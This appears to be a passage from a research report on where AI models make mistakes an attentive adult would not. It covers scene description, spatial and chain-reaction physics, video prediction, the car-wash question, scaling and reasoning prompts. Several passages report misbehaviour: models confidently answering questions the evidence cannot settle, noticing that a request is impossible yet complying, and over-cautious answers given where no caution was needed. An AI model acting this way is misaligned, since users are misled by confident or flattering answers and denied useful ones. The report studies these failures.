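| Detection | The model can't find a relevant object even when a question points to the spot | Frequent on film stills, then almost none | 0.405 |
| Recognition | It finds the object but names it wrongly | Frequent on film stills, then almost none | 0.411 |
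| Hallucination | It mentions something that is absent and is not a misnamed object | Frequent on film stills, then almost none | 0.381 |
| Scene understanding | It can name the object but left it out of the description | Frequent on film stills, then few | 0.467 |
| Spatial dependence | Its description relies on different parts of the image from those people use | Lower on film stills, about the same on photographs | 0.560 |

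Descriptions with no errors had an average similarity of 0.71. The similarity figures probably overstate the damage that a single error does, because they mix all nine models and most detection errors came from early models whose sentences were poor in other ways too.

The change of method also makes the early and late counts less comparable. A question about someone's hands directs the model to them, so an object it would otherwise have missed can lead to a scene understanding error instead. But this would only shift errors between types, and the newer models made fewer errors of every type involving objects.

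Spatial dependence is the only type of error that persists. To measure it, the researchers covered about a third of each image with a black window, in three positions, and collected new descriptions from models and people. If covering the left side changes people's descriptions most while covering the right side changes the model's most, the two rely on different regions. The researchers counted an error when a model agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other (by two standard deviations). That agreement is a correlation over only three numbers, which can vary widely by chance, so the result for a single image means little, though the averages are more trustworthy. The averages help show how human-like the models' vision is, but a description can be accurate even if it relies on an unusual part of the image.

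Describing a scene in one sentence is also a lenient test. The newer models were prompted to make a "best guess" and leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene. A model can write a good sentence about a crowded kitchen without counting the cups, identifying the nearest one or detecting that one is about to fall. An object counted as relevant only if the reference description mentioned it, so mistakes about anything else in the picture could go unnoticed. Murlidaran and Eckstein cite work that found models weak at counting, orientation and spatial relations, and they warn against taking their results as evidence of human-level performance on all perceptual tasks.

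The sample is also small for measuring rare errors. A model that makes no mistakes of a given type in 200 images could still make them in about 1.5% of all such images. "Almost eliminated" fairly describes the trend, but someone who uploads 1,000 pictures might still see 15 such mistakes.

### Working out where things are

*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) used 2,739 questions to test whether 43 models could work out how objects in a picture would look from another position, which is a different skill from recognising them. In one question, a meat can stands close to the viewer and a pudding box stands farther away, and the model must say which would appear on the left to someone looking from the left side of the scene. The answer is the pudding box, because the far edge of the table is on the left of anyone facing it from that side.

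People averaged 91.2%. Models had particular trouble with rotation, and they often answered from the camera's position when the question was about another one. They also contradicted themselves. If a mug is in front of a cube, the cube is behind the mug, but a model could get one version of the question right and the other wrong. Models also made mistakes on versions that stated the positions in words and could be answered without the picture, so better visual perception alone wouldn't fix these errors. The questions that took people longest also tended to be harder for models, which is an early hint of shared difficulty.

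As with SimpleBench, the human average is below 95%, so at least 4% of these questions don't meet the 95% rule for characteristic mistakes.

MindCube is closer to that standard. Its questions show a few views of a real scene and require the model to work out what is where, including things hidden in some of the views, or how the scene would look after a movement. Epoch AI puts people at about 95% on a subset of the test and leading models "far lower". The full test has 21,154 questions but only 3,268 images, so a model that misreads one scene can get several answers wrong. The overall score weights the three groups of questions by size, and most of the questions are in one group, called Among, so a jump in the score could come from that group alone. The human figure comes from the subset and the models' scores from the full test, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

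### Predicting a chain reaction

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested prediction with drawings that are easy to read. Each drawing shows a side view on a grid, in which person A pushes a ball and starts a chain of three to five events. The model has to predict who dies, and a physics simulator determines the correct answer. The 854 drawings form 427 pairs. The two drawings in a pair differ slightly in one measurement, and that difference determines whether one particular person lives.

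In one drawing, a stone ball 2.4 squares across rolls down a slope and reaches a pit only 1 square wide, so it can't fall in. Four wooden dominoes come next, each 1.75 squares tall. The widest gap between them is 1.5 squares, so each domino can knock over the next. After another row of dominoes, a small wooden ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw. Spikes hang from that arm above a person called C, and a stone counterweight sits on the other arm.

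A good description of the scene is enough to predict events up to this point. Working out whether C dies takes a calculation, because it depends on whether the ball outweighs the counterweight. In this world an object's mass is its area times its density, which is 0.6 for wood. The small ball has a radius of 0.5 squares, so its mass is 0.6 × π × 0.5², or about 0.471. It comes to rest 4.35 squares from the pivot, so its turning effect is 0.471 × 4.35, or about 2.05. The empty seesaw, including the counterweight, holds the arm up with a turning effect of about 1.85. The ball's turning effect is larger, so the arm comes down and the spikes hit C.

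In the twin drawing, the counterweight is 1.5 squares wide instead of 1.25. The extra stone holds the arm up, and C survives.

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, described a plausible chain reaction but got both endings wrong, predicting that C would survive in the first drawing and die in the second. When Ferrara wrote out the calculation and supplied the numbers, the model got both right.

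Ferrara used a series of hints to find out where models went wrong. On a set of 124 drawings, Opus 5.5 without hints was right 59% of the time about the person whose fate changes, when guessing would give 50%. A general reminder to consider the quantities raised this to 60%, a hint that named the deciding step raised it to 65%, and a hint that also gave the calculation raised it to 91%. When Ferrara replaced the drawings with exact coordinates in text, the model scored 64% without hints, so misreading the picture accounts for few of the errors.

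The last hint sets up the arithmetic and also supplies quantities that a still picture doesn't show, such as the speed of an arriving ball. Some of the rise from 65% to 91% comes from the model no longer having to estimate these quantities.

On the full set, the best models without hints were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which both scored 75% on the deciding person and got everything right in both twins in about 40% of pairs. Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the deciding person and got everything right in 16% of pairs. OpenAI's models have improved on the deciding person, but Anthropic's barely have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59%, 16 points below its successors, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60%, almost the same as the much newer Opus 5.5. With 854 drawings, the standard error of each of these scores is under two points.

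OpenAI's gain was also uneven. The biggest improvements were on drawings where a ball with a notch rolls over someone's head (from 56% to over 90%) and where a ball jumps a wall (from 59% to over 90%). On drawings that depend on a row of dominoes, both newer models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

The four Claude models that Ferrara tested on the full set were overconfident. They often put the deciding person's chance of death at 80% or more, or at 20% or less, but these predictions were right only 59–63% of the time.

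Not all these failures should count as characteristic mistakes. Ferrara did not test people, and few adults could tell at a glance whether a counterweight a quarter of a square wider would save C. An attentive adult might well follow the chain as far as the seesaw and then guess. The idea for the test also came from a puzzle that both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had failed, so its difficulty reflects known weaknesses of current models. DominoBench is a good measure of whether a model can turn a scene into a number, which matters for planning physical work, but a much weaker measure of how often a model will get something obvious wrong.

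### Predicting what happens in a video

Video supplies some of the information a still picture lacks, such as speed and direction. IntPhys 2, a 2025 test, has models judge whether events in simulated videos are physically possible. In *PhysVista*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that such yes-or-no judgements test shallow intuition more than an understanding of causes. Their test uses real and AI-generated videos and covers perception, reasoning and judgements of how realistic a video is. The models tested include an older and a newer one from each of two companies, which gives a short trend on identical questions.

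| Task | Questions | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, contact and setting | 200 | 85.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| Camera movement | 200 | 38.5% | 74.0% | 47.5% | 69.5% |
| Relative size of objects | 60 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Noticing that the video can't settle a question | 180 | 76.1% | 60.0% | 47.2% | 56.7% |
| Putting shuffled frames in order | 150 | 41.3% | 82.7% | 52.0% | 90.7% |
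| Explaining what caused an event | 192 | 56.8% | 77.6% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| Predicting what happens next | 135 | 48.1% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 58.5% |
| Predicting what would happen if something changed | 119 | 33.6% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 49.6% |

Both companies' models improved greatly at ordering frames and recognising camera movement, but not at judging positions. In the task of predicting what happens next, the model sees the early part of a video and chooses among possible outcomes. Opus 5.5 scored 58.5%, the best of all 16 models, but that is only about ten points above Opus 4.6, and with 135 questions a gap that size could be partly luck. GPT-6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.2.

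Some wrong options are very close to the right one, such as an object stopping just before a mark instead of exactly at it. Peng and colleagues report no human scores, so it is unclear how many of these questions an attentive adult would also miss.

GPT-6 Sol was worse than its predecessor at recognising when a video doesn't contain the answer. It scored 60% over 180 questions, down from its predecessor's 76%, a drop too large to be chance. One question was whether the friction between a hoop and someone's clothing is below a certain value, which nobody could tell by looking. Opus 5.5 improved on its predecessor, so this isn't a general trend, but a more capable model can be more willing to answer questions it should decline.

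*ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict just the next moment of a real video. A model watches the video and picks the frame that follows from several similar ones. With six frames to choose from, GPT-5.5 was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for GPT-5.4 and 34.5% for a GPT-5.3 chat model. Most of the open-weight models scored close to the 16.7% expected from guessing.

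When models failed, they often chose a frame from too late in the event. In a video of a hairdryer pointed at some paper, the next frame shows the paper starting to flutter, but one model chose a frame in which the paper had already blown far away. An adult who watched the clip would probably spot the mistake at once, although Zhu and colleagues report no human score to confirm this.

They also had models sort shuffled frames into order. GPT-5.5 got 72% of three-frame sequences right but only 40.5% of four-frame sequences, which the researchers describe as a collapse. Some drop is expected, because three frames contain three pairs to put in order and four frames contain six. A model that got each pair right 90% of the time, independently, would score 73% on three frames and 53% on four. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell further than that, so the extra pairs explain only part of its drop.

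A more serious problem for any video test is that models can answer from the text alone. In one example, a train moves from left to right, but the question describes it as moving from right to left. The model followed the question's description and confidently predicted a collision. Zhu and colleagues found that leading models often answered ordinary questions about a video correctly even without the video. Guessing from text is harder when a model must choose between similar frames, because the wording doesn't reveal the answer. A rising score on ordinary video questions may therefore reflect better guessing from language more than better vision.

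### From still pictures to action

Success at describing pictures therefore carries over only partly to predicting events. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, found a similar split with CausalPhys, a set of 3,062 questions about images and videos. One question requires the model to work out which way a door faces relative to the camera. The best of 11 models, InternVL3, averaged only 59%, just ahead of GPT-4o. All 11 date from 2025 or earlier, so the score reflects earlier models more than current ones, and there is no human score for comparison.

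Experts drew a diagram of causes and effects for every question, and another model checked how much of each diagram appeared in the written reasoning. InternVL3 mentioned about 70% of the relevant objects, attributes and events but only 31% of the causal links between them. This method probably makes the reasoning look worse than it was, since a model can use a link without stating it, just as people leave out obvious steps.

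Tang and colleagues then trained a small model on 90% of their questions, along with explanations based on the diagrams. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose 18 points, from 53% to 71%. On PhysBench, a separate test of physical understanding, it improved by only 4 points, from 58% to 62%. Training on a popular test can therefore inflate scores for physical reasoning, as it can for text.

None of these tests has a robot act on its own predictions. Unlike a model that looks at a single picture, a robot can look again and correct a slowly developing mistake before it matters, but looking again doesn't help once a glass has fallen off the table. Murlidaran and Eckstein cite a study of 18 models in which questions about what a body could do in a scene remained difficult even for newer releases. Forecasting robots' mistakes from scores on photographs would be unwise until robots have their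 own series of test results over time.

The table sorts the failures by how much the available scores reveal about their direction.

| Failure | Evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, misnaming or inventing objects in a picture | Frequent on film stills in models up to 2022, rare by 2025 (Murlidaran and Eckstein) | Fallen |
| Putting video frames in the wrong order | Accuracy up by about 40 points in two companies' models (Peng and colleagues) | Fallen, over a short period |
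| Misjudging camera movement | Accuracy up by 22 and 36 points (Peng and colleagues) | Fallen, over a short period |
| Misjudging positions and contact in a video | Between 79% and 85% for older and newer models alike (Peng and colleagues) | Not fallen |
| Miscalculating the outcome of a chain reaction | Accuracy up 16 points at OpenAI, 1 point at Anthropic (Ferrara) | Fallen at one company only |
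| Relying on different image regions from people | Down on film stills, steady on photographs (Murlidaran and Eckstein) | Partly fallen |
| Choosing the wrong next frame | Large gain with GPT-5.5, little before it (Zhu and colleagues) | Too short to tell |
| Predicting the wrong outcome of a video | Up about 10 points at Anthropic, flat at OpenAI (Peng and colleagues) | Too short to tell |
| Misjudging a scene from another viewpoint | People score 91% and about 95% on two recent tests (Zhang and colleagues; Epoch AI) | Too short to tell |
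| Acting on a wrong prediction, as a robot | Not part of any of these tests | No series |

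## Judging whether larger models will keep making fewer of these mistakes

Some errors on text, pictures and video have become rarer, but extending that trend to 2036 assumes that its causes will last. It helps to know why models make these mistakes. The car wash question is a good place to start because researchers have tested enough variations to see what leads models to the wrong answer.

### How distance outweighs the car

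To measure how strongly each of the seven models in *The Model Says Walk* leaned towards walking or driving, the researchers gave it the question, added a short label that introduces a final answer, and read off the probabilities it assigned to "walk" and "drive" as the next word. They then calculated a score in units called log-odds:

score = ln (probability of "walk" ÷ probability of "drive")

A score of zero means the model gives "walk" and "drive" equal probability, and each additional point multiplies the odds of "walk" by about 2.7. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B averaged +2.2, making "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive", or 90% likely if those are the only two options.

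The number at the end of each name below is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable weights of its network.

| Model | Average score | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 1,000,000 to 1 for walking |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 110 to 1 for walking |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 160,000 to 1 for walking |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 370 to 1 for walking |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 9 to 1 for walking |
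| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 10 to 1 for walking |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 11 to 1 for driving |

The bias did not shrink steadily with size. Across the four Qwen3 models, all from one generation, it fell, rose and fell again as size increased, and the largest model still favoured walking by hundreds to one.

The researchers then asked the question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and asked similar questions about going for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance, so a model that took this into account should favour driving just as firmly at 10 metres as at 10 kilometres. But in all seven models the leaning towards walking faded with distance much as it did for coffee, and the need to wash the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount.

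At 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B scored +6.1 for coffee and +2.4 for the car wash, so the errand weakened its preference for walking but did not reverse it. The model leaned towards driving to the car wash at 1 kilometre and towards driving for coffee at 3 kilometres. In effect, it weighed the need to bring the car against the distance, although that need should have settled the matter.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer, but its scores followed the same pattern. It preferred walking only weakly even when the coffee was 10 metres away (+0.9), so a small shift was enough to make it choose driving. Anyone who saw only its answer to the original question would think it understood more than its other answers support.

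These measurements have two limits. The method forces an immediate answer, whereas many current models write out some working first. The largest of the seven models has 120 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether the bias shrinks in models larger than that.

### Knowledge that models fail to use

Tang attributes the strong influence of distance to the models' training data. Walking is usually the sensible choice when a place is nearby, so that pattern appears millions of times in the data, and the car wash question requires a model to override it. Models averaged only 40% on Tang's questions with a hidden physical condition of this kind.

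The broader of the two tests in *The Model Says Walk* supports this account. It includes 19 scenarios, each in three versions with a strong, medium or weak misleading cue. In one scenario, the car wash is 50 metres away, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Average accuracy across 14 models was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium cue and 84% with the weak cue.

Wu and colleagues call the underlying tendency salience bias. Details that stand out, usually numbers, lead a model to start calculating before it has checked whether the plan can work. In their test of requests that cannot work as stated, models made this mistake more often when a request contained more numbers.

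It matters to a forecaster whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it, because more data might supply missing knowledge, but a model that doesn't use what it knows needs training in when to apply it. Wu and colleagues took cases in which four models had noticed the problem with a request but gone along with it anyway, and asked them only about the underlying fact, without the misleading framing. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

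That result is less surprising than it looks, because the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. It says little about the cases where a model never noticed, which are the ones most like the car wash. Even so, noticing without acting is common. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 noticed the catch and complied anyway on 44% of all requests, and it noticed and refused on 27%. (Wu and colleagues also report that it complied 86% of the time after noticing, but that calculation leaves out the requests it refused.)

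### The case for further decline

The argument that these mistakes will keep getting rarer has three premises. The first is that errors have fallen on fixed tests. The second is that the causes of that fall, which are more computation, more data and training aimed at known weaknesses, will continue. The third is that future failures will resemble past ones closely enough for the same remedies to work.

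Scores on fixed tests have improved, but the gains don't always reach the easiest questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 earlier models, released between 2020 and 2023, on additions, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They used people's expectations to rate how hard each question was. Larger models and those trained on human feedback got more answers right overall, but they weren't fully reliable even on the easiest questions, except in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and none of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% at the easiest level.

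"Easy" is defined more loosely here than in the 95% rule for characteristic mistakes. For example, people expected the average person to fail 18% of the time at making a word from the letters "efe". The models are also at least three years old.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, collected tasks on which larger models did worse. One task required models to end a well-known saying with a word other than the usual one, and larger models were more likely to give the usual ending. This resembles the car wash error, since a stronger learned pattern is harder to override. Models that were larger still later did better on several of the contest's tasks, so performance does not always keep falling as models grow.

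The best evidence on newer models comes from the second test in *The Model Says Walk*, which used model versions from July 2026. It has 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a word or two. A hidden condition decides the answer in one version and is absent from the other. The car wash question could be paired with one about going there to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine. A model that says "drive" both times got the original question right out of habit. The score is therefore the share of cautious answers (such as "drive") when the condition applies minus the share when it is absent. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always says "drive" scores 0.

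| | Cautious answer when needed | Cautious answer when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

On questions where the hidden condition applies, the best models now make almost no errors, which is a change from what Zhou and colleagues described. Some of the improvement, though, comes from a general tendency to give the cautious answer. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave the cautious answer to both versions of 19 scenarios, and it did not usually miss the condition in any scenario. Excess caution is a milder fault than missing the condition, since driving to buy a gift card is wasteful but still gets you the card. The human figures slightly overstate how well people do, because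 the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed.

The ten models still do worst on questions of the car wash type, where something or someone has to be present at the destination. They answered these correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of hidden condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

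Another worry about fixed tests is contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-maximum accuracy on both published questions and new ones that experts had written for the study. The study covered only multiple-choice questions in a narrow field, but it shows that high scores do not always depend on having seen the questions. High accuracy can also hide unreliability. *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of twelve models as tools for medical exams, found that several made no mistakes when they finished the task but failed outright on at least one of three runs.

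The premise that the causes will continue is hardest to defend for model size alone. The car wash bias did not shrink steadily across the Qwen3 models. On the test by Wu and colleagues, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided 14% of the traps, while the older DeepSeek-R1 avoided 24%. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on the paired test. The difference in format may explain part of this contrast. The paired test offers two actions, one of them right, and choosing between them is easier than noticing a problem and objecting to it unprompted, as the test by Wu and colleagues requires.

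A supporter of the premise can reply that size is only part of the explanation. Qwen3.5-27B is slightly smaller than Qwen3-32B but comes from a later generation, and its odds in favour of walking were about 9 to 1, compared with 370 to 1 for the older model. On the traps, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each did better than the version before. These gains suggest that changes in training can reduce the error even if size has no steady effect. A forecast based only on the growth of computing power would therefore miss much of what matters.

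The errors show some pattern, so future failures may resemble past ones. In the broader test in *The Model Says Walk*, 12 of 14 models had the most trouble with conditions about presence. If failures come in recognisable kinds, developers can work on a whole kind at once.

A remedy may fix only the familiar examples, or replace one error with its opposite. A small Llama model that had learned the published sibling puzzle still did poorly on a close variant. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check first whether a task is feasible greatly increased the share of traps it avoided. But every request in their test contained a trap, so a model that had only become more suspicious would have improved too. The paired test can detect this. In that test, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first barely changed how often it answered cautiously when caution was needed, but raised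 the rate by five percentage points when it was not. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and reminder produced a clear improvement, and it was small.

However, the graduate students' questions in *Blind-Spots-Bench* covered many kinds of failure, and GPT-5.5 consistently failed far fewer of them than GPT-5 did. Some of the improvement therefore extends beyond any single famous example.

### The case against

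Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples. On this argument, models will keep making silly mistakes because everyday life produces so many rare combinations of circumstances that a model will always meet new ones.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that, for isolated facts such as birthdays, a model that has only been pre-trained should invent answers at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing else about a person reveals the date.

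The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone sorts 10,000 chatbot requests by type, and 300 of them are the only request of their type. Turing's estimate is that about 3% of future requests will be of types not in the sample. New types may never run out, but their share of requests can become small as the sample grows.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so the result for them does not apply directly to the car wash question. That question depends on the rule that a thing has to be present for someone to work on it. A model that learned this rule could apply it to cars, boats, bicycles and endless combinations nobody has written about. The evidence that models have learned it is weak, though. Qwen3-8B answered all six wordings of the car wash question incorrectly, but answered two of six wordings about filling up at a petrol station correctly.

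*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. The proof is consistent with a system that makes one error in a billion answers, so it gives a forecaster no reason to expect any particular error rate in 2036.

Another argument is that training rewards confident guesses over admissions of ignorance. Kalai and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI at the time, compare models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so students should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, students should guess only when they are more than 75% sure.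 *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers, and that models learn this preference from them.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects the incentive to guess. They had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and decline to reply if their two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that this cautious version cut wrong answers from 44% to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore rank the cautious version lower. When the instructions stated how the test scored wrong answers and blanks, the cautious version did better for all four models.

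Events since then have partly supported the argument and partly weakened its pessimism. Most of the popular tests that the researchers reviewed still reward guessing. When wrong answers were penalized by three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. But Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models and that the problem can be fixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right, an ability developers can build on.

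The guessing argument explains invented birthdays better than it explains characteristic mistakes. A model that favours walking by a million to one is too confident to be guessing, so a penalty for wrong answers wouldn't make it abstain. "I don't know" would also be a poor answer to a question that any adult can answer. The argument fits better when a model notices an impossible request and complies anyway, since exams rarely reward a student for rejecting the question.

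Kalai and colleagues attribute some failures on easy questions to a different cause. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. Models read text in chunks instead of letters, which makes letters hard to count. A different way of representing text could remove that error, so it doesn't set a lasting minimum error rate.

The remaining argument is that text leaves out much of what people learn from physical experience. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who led AI research at Meta for many years. People learn how objects behave by watching and handling them, and much of what they learn is too obvious to write down. On this view, training on more text won't give models this knowledge.

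Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against a strong version of this claim in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six models written tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. In one physical task, the answer depends on whether a surface reflects or absorbs sunlight, so it changes when a calm lake is replaced with ploughed earth. The models averaged 81% on the physical tasks, slightly below their 85% on language.

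The researchers also identified the small fraction of units in each network that mattered most for each task. When they disrupted the units for one physical task, accuracy fell by 16% on other physical tasks but by only about 4% on other kinds of task. GPT-2, a much older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, had no separate group of units for physical reasoning. A language model can therefore develop such a group, and it seems to do so as it becomes able to solve the problems.

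A model that has that ability may still fail to use it when it's needed, as in the car wash example. An average of 81% also leaves plenty of errors. The argument that models need physical experience is stronger for video. Between generations, models barely improved at judging positions, and only one of two companies' models got better at predicting what happens next. Those models already learn from images as well as text, so LeCun's supporters would have to argue that learning from recordings is not enough either.

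### The premise in dispute

Most of the disagreement is about whether future failures will resemble past ones. People on both sides can accept that scores on existing tests have improved and that developers will keep spending on computation and training. On easy questions, the sceptics' most relevant argument is that rare combinations never run out, so fixing known failures won't prevent the next ones.

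Fixing known kinds of mistake lowers the overall rate more when those kinds make up a larger share of failures. Suppose AI systems make ten characteristic mistakes per 1,000 easy questions, and developers eliminate 90% of those that belong to known kinds. The rate falls to 2.8 per 1,000 if eight of the ten are of known kinds, but only to 7.3 if three are. The organisers of a refreshed test could estimate this share by recording, in each new round, how many failures belonged to kinds found in earlier rounds.

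## Judging whether longer reasoning removes these mistakes

Models often fail to use a relevant fact they have. Written reasoning is the remedy that most directly targets this fault. A model that writes down the purpose of a trip before choosing how to travel is more likely to account for the need to bring the car. A forecaster could expect characteristic mistakes to become rarer as developers enable reasoning more widely, provided that reasoning reliably prevents them and that the products people use actually reason when such questions come up.

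### Stating the goal first

A model's own words influence what it writes next. Once it writes that the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" becomes a likely continuation. If it goes straight from the distance to a recommendation, the purpose of the trip has less influence on the answer. The model can also list conditions that the question leaves out, such as where the car is now, or check its answer by imagining the user arriving on foot.

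In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026), an independent researcher, tested how stating the goal affected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away. Jo varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's question. Some versions required the model to set out the situation, task, action and result, a scheme job candidates use for interview answers. Some supplied facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway.

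| Instructions before the question | Answers choosing to drive, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and her car | 6 |
| Adviser, with the four steps | 17 |
| Adviser, with the four steps and the facts | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

Even when it had the car's location, the model usually recommended walking. The four steps worked much better, apparently because of the line about the task. In all 17 right answers, that line described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described getting the person there.

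Writing more did not help by itself. The instruction to act as an expert adviser made the answers longer and raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds, about as long as the 7.9 seconds with the four steps, but every answer was still wrong.

Getting 17 right answers in only 20 runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. A bigger problem is that Jo asked a single question, and the right answer was always "drive". The four steps may only have made the model more likely to say "drive". In *The Model Says Walk*, one instruction raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points on a set of questions with hidden conditions but did not improve its score on the paired questions.

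### The same steps in a longer prompt

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tried the four steps in a real product, an interview-coaching tool whose system prompt had grown to more than 60 lines. These tests used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line prompt, the model chose driving in all 20 runs and in all 100 runs of a larger check. With the same steps inside the long prompt, it chose driving in none of 20 runs with one job candidate's profile and in six of 20 (30%) with another's.

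The gap is far too large to be due to chance, although 100 right answers out of 100 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

Jo blames the order of the answer. The long prompt told the model to "lead with specifics", which pushed it to give a verdict before working through the steps, so the steps couldn't shape that verdict. In a separate trial, one reply first recommended walking, then went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

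The counts support this explanation only in part. If the model had reasoned correctly but too late, its replies should at least have mentioned that the car had to be there. None of the 20 replies with the first profile did. Seven replies with the second profile did, but only two of those also counted as recommending driving. The long prompt also asked for 30 to 60 words in most answers and told the model to play a candidate in an interview, and either instruction could have cut the reasoning short. Jo changed all of this at once, so the experiment can't separate the causes. Jo also never asked Sonnet 4.6 the question without the four steps, so we can't tell how much the steps contributed to its perfect score.

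The model's built-in thinking mode was off in the March runs because Jo had set the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary, and doing so on this model turns the mode off. A developer could accidentally disable reasoning in the same way. Built-in reasoning comes before the visible answer, so an instruction to lead with the conclusion should do less damage when the mode is on, but Jo did not test this.

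### How reasoning leads a model astray

Reasoning can also entrench a bad first guess. When Sonnet 4.5 gave a wrong answer in the February study, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model corrected itself in 53 of 54 cases where it had not used the four steps, but in only two of four where it had. Jo suggests that a model is less likely to change its answer after it has built an orderly case for walking. Four cases are very few, however. The follow-up question also nearly reveals the answer, so an ordinary user who asks "are you sure?" might get fewer corrections.

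Models show a similar habit in theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what someone else knows or believes. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes models that start from the answer options and look for a way to justify one. Making them work out an answer before matching it to the options reduced the problem. Longer reasoning was associated with failure on these tasks, though a confusing question could cause both the longer reasoning and the failure.

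Longer reasoning can also make models more easily distracted by irrelevant detail. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models that they had an apple and an orange, added unrelated mathematics, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% with long reasoning. With unrelated computer code instead, its score fell to about 80%. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then went back to the distracting material. Hardly any attentive adult would miss these questions, so the errors that longer reasoning produced are very probably characteristic mistakes.

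OpenAI's o3 held fairly steady on the mathematical version when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. With five distracting passages, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer, but only when the researchers ranked the answers by the length the model had chosen. The longer answers may have been long because the model was already confused. Opus 4's accuracy also fell when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, so the extra reasoning itself seems to have caused that decline.

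Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy. It also did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, where larger models had once done worse than smaller ones, so longer reasoning does not necessarily lower accuracy on tasks where increasing model size does.

A model can also make a mistake because a question resembles a familiar type. In April 2026 the blogger chorrocks recorded DeepSeek R1 working out that the car had to be at the car wash, then deciding that the question was a riddle and recommending walking (*The Carwash Test, Part II*). In May the model still took the question for a riddle but kept the right answer. Each result comes from a single run, so the change could be an improvement or luck.

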